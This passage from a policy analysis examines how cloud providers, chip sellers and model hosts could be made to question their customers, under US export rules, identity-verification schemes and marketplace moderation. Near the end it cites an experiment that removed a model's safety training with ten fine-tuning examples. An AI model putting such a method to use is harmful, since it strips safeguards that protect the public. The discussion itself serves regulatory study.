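A before-and-after comparison cannot show that a new law caused the changes in practice seen around the same time. The global financial crisis began within months of the Italian statute and could explain why international banks stayed away. Some Italian scholars also thought the statute mostly restated existing law. Lawsuits remained rare, which Boreiko and Lombardo say could mean that the statute changed little, that the system was working, or that private lawsuits were ineffective. The study also measured which gatekeepers companies hired, and a prestigious auditor does not necessarily ask better questions.

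### When the customer pays the gatekeeper

The issuer pays both its underwriters and its auditor, so either can lose income by objecting. More than half of what Enron paid Arthur Andersen in 2000 was for consulting and other work outside the audit. An audit partner who challenged Enron's accounts therefore risked losing both kinds of fees. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays.

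Judge Cote ruled that a jury could find "an egregious refusal to see the obvious" in the failures that investors alleged in Andersen's work for WorldCom, according to Accounting Today's *Judge nixes Andersen dismissal in WorldCom fraud*. WorldCom's banks also had conflicts of interest. Cote writes that Salomon Smith Barney, which helped lead both bond sales, guaranteed personal debts that WorldCom's chief executive owed to an affiliated bank. The investors also alleged that Salomon had published misleading research on WorldCom to win more of the company's business.

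Like an auditor, a cloud provider depends on fees from the customers it would have to question. But it does not vouch for them, so a front company has less reason than Enron had to pay extra for a false endorsement.

The conflict also depends on how much of a provider's income comes from each customer. A provider with thousands of small customers loses little by refusing one, but a salesperson who earns commission on a large order may still want to accept it. The provider could reduce that risk by giving the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the sale. This would not help a provider that relies on one customer for most of its income. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Microsoft is unlikely to be a front company, but a smaller provider could depend as heavily on a customer with an obscure foreign owner.

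Cloud contracts often include indemnities as well, in which the customer promises to cover losses caused by its misuse of the service. A front company with no assets can't keep that promise, so the provider would bear the loss. But a well-funded customer could repay the provider, which would then have much less reason to ask questions. Lawmakers could ban indemnities that cover penalties for breaching a duty of inquiry, but the underwriters' experience suggests companies may honour them even when courts would not enforce them. The SEC's rule against indemnities for auditors has worked better, probably in part because the agency has brought cases against auditors who broke it.

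## Questions cloud providers ask, or may have to ask

A cloud provider knows a lot about its customers because it has to bill them and keep its machines running. It usually doesn't know who really owns a customer or what the customer is computing. American officials have tried since 2021 to make providers ask about both. The rule that finally took effect in November 2026 is almost entirely about who the customer is.

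### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues describe what a provider can learn without opening a customer's files. Most of this information comes from records the provider already has.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The name, address and email the customer gave | Whether they are real, and who owns the company |
| Payment | Which bank or card pays, and from which country | Where the money originally came from |
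| The order | How many chips, of what type, for how long, and how they connect | How hard the customer worked them |
| Machine readings | Power draw, chip activity and memory use | What the model is for |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and the addresses at each end | The content, which customers usually encrypt |

A provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done from the order alone. A thousand H100s running for thirty days at their full 16-bit speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4.

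Machine readings and network traffic can also suggest what kind of job a customer ran. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data with each other. When a finished model serves the public, the load rises and falls with its users' day, and more traffic goes to and from the internet. Heim and colleagues think providers could learn to tell these jobs apart, although the methods need more research and a customer could try to disguise its work.

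Customers' code and data are mostly off limits to cloud providers, partly because contracts forbid access. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider's engineers could often open the files, but few companies would rent from a provider that read their trade secrets. This limits what a duty of inquiry can achieve, because a model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins may look the same to a provider that doesn't inspect the code or data.

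Resellers hide even more about who is using the chips. If a provider rents chips to a company that rents them out again, the account name and payments are the reseller's, not the end user's. Brown Brothers Harriman had the same problem with the undisclosed clients of foreign banks.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for large customers

Egan and Heim propose checks only on customers whose computing use passes a threshold, which would exempt most customers. The provider would verify the customer's identity and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, compare the answer with actual use, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They see two advantages over restricting chip sales. The government could limit how much computing a customer gets without banning access altogether, and the provider could suspend access at any time.

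They want the government to adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold would let increasingly capable models through each year. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold would catch more ordinary businesses over time, and lowering it to cover those models would catch still more businesses.

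A threshold based on total operations also makes it hard for the provider to know when to start asking questions. If a customer books 10,000 H100s for three months, the provider can work out at signing that the job could exceed the GPT-4 figure. The provider can't tell this in advance if a customer rents a thousand chips month by month, and by the time the total passes the threshold, the training is nearly over. Providers could add up each customer's use and ask their questions well before it reaches the threshold.

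### American proposals from 2021 to 2025

The first American attempt to make cloud providers question their customers was a response to hacking. Foreign attackers rent servers from US companies, use them against American targets and move on before investigators can get the records. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders.

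Commerce published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. A US provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number and source of payment, along with the IP addresses the customer logged in from. It would also have had to identify beneficial owners and make sure its foreign resellers ran similar checks. The proposal set no minimum order and included free trials. Although the duty covered only foreign customers, a provider would have had to check every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

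The proposal would also have required American providers to report to the Commerce Department when foreigners used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had told the department to collect this information and had provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take a thousand H100s about eight years.

Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still have a legal basis. But that order directs Commerce to propose rules and doesn't itself require providers to ask anything.

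California's legislature passed a version that applied to domestic customers too. SB 1047, a 2024 bill mainly about the safety duties of AI developers, also covered companies operating computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The duty began when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

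The operator would then have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the information again each time the customer came back for that much computing;
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any models the customer was training or running on the cluster.

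The bill set fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation of these duties. Its duty of inquiry was fairly complete, with all five parts, but would have covered a few dozen customers at most. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to the questions for cluster customers, but California's narrower 2025 law on AI safety left those questions out.

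The last attempt before the November rule concerned foreign ownership. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. A foreign-owned customer might have avoided those controls by training a model on American chips and sending the weights to its parent company. The agency therefore added "red flag 28" to its list of warning signs, to guide providers on when to inquire about models trained for foreign-owned customers.

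BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission removed the export classification for model weights. That ended the licence requirement red flag 28 was meant to protect, so the red flag no longer has a purpose.

### What the November 2026 rule regulates

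BIS had long said that renting out chips was not exporting them, so Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows the old position considerably but does not overturn it.

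The rule regulates the chips. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, or in Macau. Their access can be direct or indirect, and BIS refers to computing supplied "to or for" them. The licence requirement should therefore still apply if such a company rents through a reseller or hires a foreign contractor to train its model, provided the supplier knows about it.

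The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not on its face cover chips that never leave the United States. In its summary, BIS describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". A Chinese-owned firm might therefore avoid the rule by renting a thousand chips in Virginia, but it would be covered if it rented them in Malaysia. The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have covered the Virginia rental.

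The interim final rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The agency that has to answer companies' questions about the rule therefore did not draft it.

### How many chips reach the threshold

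The rule counts computing power as "significant" when the chips' combined score exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832, and 758 of them exceed the threshold. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, it would take fewer of its later chips.

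| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | about 335 |
| B300 (2025) | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the server | about 200 to 225 |

Nvidia sells one version of the B300 in racks of 72, and three of those racks together exceed the threshold. A single rack of Rubin, the B300's successor, comes close to the threshold or exceeds it, depending on which of the chip's published speeds counts.

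A chip's score depends on the type of arithmetic it does best. Much of the B300's score comes from very fast 4-bit operations, which suit running a finished model better than training one. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use for training, 200 B300s are about two-thirds as fast as 758 H100s. The rule is therefore somewhat stricter for customers who train models on newer chips.

This threshold is far lower than the earlier ones. SB 1047 would have applied only to operators of clusters at least roughly a hundred times larger. Leading developers use clusters far above the new threshold, so the rule covers many customers who could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. The threshold is easier to defend as a limit on running models, since a few hundred chips can serve a capable model to many users.

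BIS's wording is unclear on whether the limit applies to each of a data center's Chinese customers or to all of them combined. It refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in others to supplying "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms without a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest, which suggests that the limit applies to the total, and a cautious provider would assume that it does.

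Providers also have to add up computing across "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents 150 B300s to Chinese customers in Malaysia and another 100 in Indonesia. Each site is below the limit, but together they exceed it, so the provider needs a licence if it runs the two sites as one. If the sites are separate, it may not need one. The distinction makes some sense, because chips that can't exchange data quickly are much less useful for training a large model. However, they can still run many copies of a smaller one.

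### Existing customers and later changes

The rule also applies if a data center has no Chinese customers when the chips are delivered but its operator signs one the following year. If the new business takes the data center over the threshold, the owner, the operator or another party to the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had nothing to do with the original export. The operator therefore has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive. Building the chips into a foreign server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exception for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

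Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That could be worse than a fine for a foreign operator that needs a steady supply of new chips, but it would matter less to one that doesn't expect to buy more from American suppliers.

The treatment of past business is harder to defend. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. A provider that accepted Chinese customers in 2024 could point to BIS's advice that such rentals were not exports. If BIS penalized it anyway, other companies would have less reason to trust official guidance, which they need in order to know what to ask under a duty of inquiry.

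The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). An American provider can therefore expand in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American provider still needs a licence if it supplies too much computing to Chinese companies.

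### "Reason to know" in export law

The data center rule depends on what counts as knowledge. US export regulations define the term to include "reason to know" and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning others. Because conscious disregard can be enough, this standard is broader than wilful blindness in copyright law, which always requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

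The case against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, shows how prosecutors prove this. The company sold to a Chinese military university on the Entity List and used another name for the customer. According to the US Justice Department, its head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. Prosecutors rarely have evidence this good, because few companies discuss their evasions in email. Cadence agreed in 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

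The best evidence may come from a cloud provider's own records. The missing website would not by itself give a provider reason to know that the two-month-old firm had a Chinese parent. But the provider could hardly claim ignorance if its records also showed that a bank in Shenzhen paid the bill, most logins came from China and the firm's only director worked for a Chinese AI company. Knowledge matters here in a way it did not in the copyright cases, where Cox could lawfully carry on despite knowing about piracy.

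A provider that collects little information can more easily claim that it lacked knowledge. BIS tries to address this with the rule's due diligence requirement, which it describes "as part of complying with this new control". The wording seems to make the checks part of obeying the licence requirement, so it isn't clear that a careless provider breaks the rule if none of its customers turns out to be barred. The wording also gives no assurance that a careful provider is protected. A stockbroker who makes reasonable inquiries can keep an exemption, but a careful cloud provider has to argue that it lacked knowledge, which its record of questions and answers should help it show.

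### How a chip seller finds out about a data center's customers

A chip seller has none of the provider's records. It knows which company is buying the chips, but the rule depends on which companies will rent them. The seller therefore has to ask the buyer, which wants the chips and so has a reason to give reassuring answers.

Suppose a new data center in Malaysia orders 2,000 B300s. The seller would need to ask which customers have reserved capacity, how many chips each will get, where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and whether the site will link to others. The buyer may reply that its contracts keep customers' names confidential. A reasonable compromise would be a signed list of the parents' locations and the number of chips for each, which an independent auditor would have the right to check against the contracts. Refusing even that is a red flag, which the seller should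 resolve before shipping.

Checking a customer's ownership takes more work than checking its location. A supplier may not need a licence to supply a Singapore company in which a Chinese investor holds 30 percent. But its due diligence has to cover the investor too, and it must decide whether the investor in fact controls the company from China.

The seller is responsible for what it knows at the time of sale. If a Chinese tenant arrives a year later, the operator has to seek the licence. But the seller would have to ask again before the next shipment, and would have little excuse if it had read about the tenant in the news.

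Nvidia's requirement that foreign providers get at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China is a poor substitute for these questions. A provider with 10,000 B300s could get 10 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers and supply them with about 1,000 chips. It would easily meet Nvidia's requirement but exceed the government's threshold more than four times over. A small provider with 100 B300s and only Chinese customers would fail Nvidia's requirement but stay within the government's threshold.

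### Who the customer is and what it does

Under the November rule, whether a provider needs a licence depends almost entirely on who the customer is, not on what the customer uses the chips for. A provider needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that looks for tumours in scans, but not to rent them to a French company that trains a model for designing toxins, unless some other export control applies. The only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what people see. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

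It is practical to start with identity because a customer can usually prove its ownership with company registers, shareholder lists and bank records, whereas its plans are hard to verify. Even the recommender exception may be hard to police, because a provider would have to rely on the customer's description and whatever it could infer from the chips' activity.

Nationality is a crude measure of danger, though. It is relevant to keeping computing power from the Chinese state, which may be able to compel help from any company based in China, but much less relevant to preventing cyberattacks or weapons development, which people of any nationality can plan. The licensing process makes the rule slightly less strict, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case and could approve the hospital's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing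 Commodities* (2026) had already changed the policy on licences to sell certain chips to China itself.

Rules about conduct need different triggers. SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to ask about business purpose only when a customer used an enormous amount of computing, and the 2024 proposal set a similar limit for training reports. Both would have applied to the French company only if its model was very large. Specialized models for biology often aren't, so a better trigger might be a red flag, such as a customer that says it is doing biological research but has no scientific staff. None of the American proposals for cloud providers took that approach.

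### Congress, the European Union and Britain

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which lapsed, and another by a large majority in January 2026, which also needs Senate approval. BIS avoided waiting for the Act by regulating chips instead. The Act could still extend the controls to chips inside the United States and reduce the risk that a court finds BIS has exceeded its powers.

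European law puts few duties on cloud providers to question their customers. The EU's AI Act regulates the developers of general-purpose models, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure from 2023. It does not require the cloud provider to report the training or question the customer. The EU's main cybersecurity directive protects customers from attackers by requiring cloud providers to secure their own systems and report serious incidents. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, takes the same approach to data centers, and neither measure does much to find attackers among the customers.

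Sanctions are the main exception. European and British providers may not make funds or economic resources available to people on sanctions lists, so they have reason to check customers' names and owners. These checks can identify listed people, but not an unlisted firm with worrying plans. The November rule also still applies to American chips in European data centers, so a provider in Frankfurt may have to ask about Chinese ownership because of American law.

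### How well cloud providers meet Kraakman's conditions

Direct penalties are weakest against the customers the November rule targets. A Chinese AI company with no American assets has little to fear from an American fine. Police and courts can reach an American start-up, so the case for questioning it depends on harms so serious that punishing it afterwards would not be enough.

Providers' incentives mostly favour accepting the order. At $2 an hour for each chip, a thousand H100s bring in about $17 million a year. In figures since November, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is right, providers are taking the rule seriously. Barred companies may still have lost less computing than that, because a cautious provider may also delay lawful deals and some customers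 may have found another supplier.

The hardest condition to meet is that gatekeepers can reliably prevent misconduct. A provider that cuts off a customer can't stop it from looking for chips elsewhere, and SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Nobody can measure smuggling precisely, but even a tenth of that number would far exceed a threshold of a few hundred chips.

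The rule may push some chips out of data centers and toward buyers who are harder to control. In *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reports that sellers put thousands of B300s up for sale after the rule took effect, and that one of them, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Once such a buyer has a chip, no provider can question the user or switch the chip off. This evidence is early and comes from people with chips to sell, so it doesn't show that the rule has backfired. Supply in China also seems tight. Shortly before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. If renting abroad becomes difficult and buying becomes expensive, barred companies will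 get less computing even if some chips leak.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may also train models at home and run them overseas. The work of running a model is easier to divide among small data centers, each below the threshold, than the work of training one. The linked-center test could therefore become the most important part of the rule.

Questioning customers who place large orders takes a reasonable amount of work. A provider has relatively few customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, and it often negotiates those contracts individually. Its lawyers and engineers already talk to the customer for weeks, so asking who owns the company and what it will use the chips for adds fairly little work.

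Questioning customers is much less promising for small orders. A fraudster or someone making abusive images may need only one chip for an hour, as do thousands of students and programmers. The provider can't see the images and has no reason to treat the order as suspicious. An identity check would help the police afterwards, which was the purpose of the 2021 executive order, unless the customer had used a stolen card and a false name. For misuse on that scale, the company that runs the model or distributes the app usually has more evidence to work with.

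## Model hosts: identity checks for hosted models, rules for downloads

A company that runs a model for customers receives their prompts and generates the answers, so it can notice misuse that a cloud provider would miss. It can question customers when they sign up, watch how they use the model and close their accounts. A site that distributes model files can't watch or cut off anyone who has downloaded them, so it has to ask any questions before the download.

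Some hosts offer both hosted models and downloads. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, lets people download model files and also rents out machines to run them on. A duty of inquiry should therefore depend on the service a host is providing, not the kind of company it is.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before unlocking some of its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current checks, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration or tax number, official documents and an account of its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the applicant for risk. The person applying must show a physical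 ID and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for someone who loses an account to open another.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists similar requirements for users of its Claude models. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona may keep it. That protects users' privacy to some extent, but it doesn't settle who would be responsible if Persona approved a false ID.

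Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lets the company ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the policy applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, not to business customers. The information can include an ID scan, a photo or video of the face, and a template of its geometry. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) noted that the policy does not explain what leads to a check, and suggested that Anthropic might want the checks to restore two models that the US government had just blocked for foreign users. That seems unlikely to have been the original reason, because Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, before the block, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026).

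Anthropic's identity checks apply to accounts it has flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If so, they work like a red-flag duty. OpenAI's checks on organizations depend instead on the product or model the customer wants, so a customer who has done nothing suspicious may still face one.

Neither company's list of documents mentions beneficial owners. A front company with genuine registration papers and a director willing to show a passport might pass, unless OpenAI's risk screening caught it. The gap matters less for fraud or image abuse, where the police can at least look for the person named on a genuine ID.

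### Vetted access to hacking tools

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their own software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic chose organizations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

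Choosing customers by invitation is stricter than a duty of inquiry, but it doesn't work for large numbers of customers. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations to need such tools. It now takes applications through a wider, three-tier scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | What applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business check, a description of their work, basic account security |
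| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems in order to test them | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a genuine testing team or firm, stricter security, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government |

To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It also needs a recent contract, test report or client reference. A two-month-old firm with no website would not qualify, but it could still apply for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days.

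Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. In 1962 the SEC took a similar view of customers' unsupported statements. But applicants vouch for their own security controls, and some must also confirm that they will have permission for every future test from someone with authority over the system. Anthropic can't easily check that promise, because a request to break into a bank's network may look the same whether or not the bank has agreed to it.

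Monitoring makes up for some of this. By default, the program requires Anthropic to keep customers' data so that people can review suspicious activity. Organizations that are exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can use the program for internal work without having their data kept. For them, the questions at the start matter more because Anthropic can check less afterwards.

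An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, gave several reasons for refusing an organization, including that its main business was not defensive or that Anthropic could not confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are a better test of danger than the November rule on chips, which depends almost entirely on where a customer's parent company is based, but they also give Anthropic a great deal of discretion.

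OpenAI initially opened its tools more widely than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with OpenAI's tiers, which gave more powerful capabilities to users who passed stricter checks. The two approaches have since become more alike. OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work, open to individuals, and a Red tier for authorized attacks, open only to organizations. OpenAI asks applicants about their security experience and planned work. A purchase or commercial contract does not guarantee approval, which should help keep sales staff from deciding who gets access.

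A stockbroker who is unhappy with a customer's answers can only refuse the sale, but under these schemes a model host can still let the customer use the ordinary model. Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5 was the same model as its public Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. The identity check therefore determines what the model will do for a customer, and a mistaken refusal harms the customer less than losing the whole service would. Neither company's description of its program includes figures on refused applicants or on misuse by approved ones, so it is hard to judge how well the vetting works.

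### Resellers and who should ask

Many customers use a model through another company instead of buying it from the developer. That company may be a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, a routing service that gives customers a single account and forwards their requests to models from many companies, or the maker of an app built around the model. The developer may then know only that company's identity.

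*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) takes up the idea of an "accountability horizon" from research by Cobbe, Veale and Singh. Each company in an AI supply chain can see the businesses it deals with directly but little beyond them. As a result, no single company has both the knowledge and the control needed to ensure that everyone follows the rules.

OpenAI bars approved Daybreak customers from passing their access on to anyone outside their organization or building it into a product for their own customers, though it has a separate program for partners that want to do so. Anthropic instead tries to check the reseller's customers itself. A customer who uses Claude through a cloud platform has to open an Anthropic account, link it to the cloud account, prove control of that account and apply to Anthropic directly. On one of Google's platforms, the customer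 must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of suspicious activity, so for now only organizations with a data-retention exemption can use the program there.

Anthropic has different rules for security firms that want to use the program to serve their own clients:

- A firm can apply to offer a service in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished work.
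- It can apply to sell a defensive product that uses the model, provided that clients can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- It can't yet offer a product in which clients write their own prompts.

The more control the final user has over the model, the less Anthropic relies on the firm in between. That makes sense, because a client who receives only a finished report has little opportunity to misuse the model.

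All these rules concern special access. For ordinary use, the developer can often identify only the reseller's account. Suppose a coding tool sends requests from its 10,000 users through one account. If a user asks for help breaking into a bank, the developer may detect the request without knowing who made it. The developer can then complain to the tool's maker or cut off all 10,000 users. The maker knows the user's name and payment card but may never look at the prompts. If the maker attached a code identifying the user to each request, the developer could tell the maker which user was responsible without learning the user's name. OpenAI and Anthropic already let customers send such codes.

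This suggests that the company that signs up the final user should check identity, because it has the contract and payment details, and that the company whose machines run the model should watch for misuse, because it processes the prompts. Riegler and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about a different duty, assessing how dangerous a system is. They would assign it to whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do, which in their case is the company that builds the software around the model.

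A law would also have to say who is responsible if nobody questions the customer. When World Trade Financial sold shares for the promoters of iStorage, it wrongly assumed that the transfer agent had investigated. One solution is to make the company that deals directly with the final user responsible, unless another company has agreed in writing to do the checks. With an open model, there may be no other company to do them, because anyone can download the files and sell access to the model, and the developer may not know.

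### GPT-4chan and the rules of model marketplaces

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) studies sites where users upload models for others to download. It begins with GPT-4chan, a model made in 2022 by Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher. Kilcher took an open language model and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He used GPT-4chan to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in their browsers.

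Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people run it without technical skill. Staff eventually blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and could also help researchers detect hateful speech.

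Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a site could remove a model, each of which resembles a legal standard. The first is the developer's intent, which is often clear from the model's title and description. The second is the site's knowledge that people have misused the model, which resembles knowledge-based liability. The third is what people might do with the model, which they compare to strict liability. This third ground takes the most work to apply because somebody has to test the model or predict how people will use it. It could also lead sites to remove a large share of general-purpose models, since most of them can do some harm.

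Hugging Face's rules now use all three. Its first terms of service, from 2021, barely covered content, and a policy from August 2022 still had no clear standards for models. In June 2023, the company adopted a list of restricted content that also applied to models. The list includes sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, malicious code and content that promotes weapons development.

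Hugging Face also enforces the licences that developers attach to their models. Some of these ban particular uses, such as predicting who will commit crimes. In 2023, the site removed a model that apparently let users make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. Staff cited the licence of the software behind it, which prohibited political and religious activities. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had received a request in 2021 to remove similar programs and apparently left many up. A site that enforces every term in a licence can end up banning lawful satire because of a rule a developer wrote.

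GitHub had already found it hard to judge tools by what they might do. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to attack Microsoft's email servers, while hacking groups were attacking them. Security researchers complained, because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub proposed removing tools that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting users it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use its own servers to deliver malware. GitHub also took down a program for downloading YouTube videos after a complaint from the record industry, then restored it on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight such complaints. A smaller site might have left the program down, because checking whether a complaint is valid can cost more than removing the file.

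Civitai, a marketplace for image models, banned sexual images of real people, but it hosted models of specific real people as well as pornographic ones. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported that users could combine the two. A moderator who checked each model separately might find that both followed the rules. Gorwa and Veale list Civitai's November 2023 policy as not explicitly covering anything beyond what people generated or how they used the models.

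### Gated downloads

On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a download, so that users must accept a licence and share their contact details before they can get the file. Gorwa and Veale give the example of StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. Terms that users click to accept create a stronger contract than terms merely posted on the site, but an email address reveals little about who someone is or what they plan to do.

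A download site could demand an ID, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but one dishonest or careless user could still make the files available to everyone else. Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the files publicly. Someone who has the files may also be able to remove the model's refusals. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The method also worked on a closed model, because its developer let customers train it further. But a company that provides such training can inspect the examples and shut down the retrained model, which a download site cannot do.

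Gates are therefore most useful for a dangerous model with few legitimate users, such as one that helps design viruses. The developer could check each laboratory before sending it the files, or might prefer to run the model itself. For a popular image model already on thousands of computers, a new gate would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

### Models made to imitate real people

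A common way to make sexual images of a real person is to combine a general image model with a LoRA, a small file that adapts the model to a particular face, body or style. Someone with a good home computer can make a LoRA from a few dozen photographs. This takes too little computing to meet any plausible threshold for cloud providers, so the sites that distribute these files are a more promising place to act.

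*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the information published with each model on Civitai and Hugging Face and counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. The study could not count the images people made, and some people probably made nothing sexual with the models they downloaded. It would also have missed models whose descriptions concealed whom they depicted.

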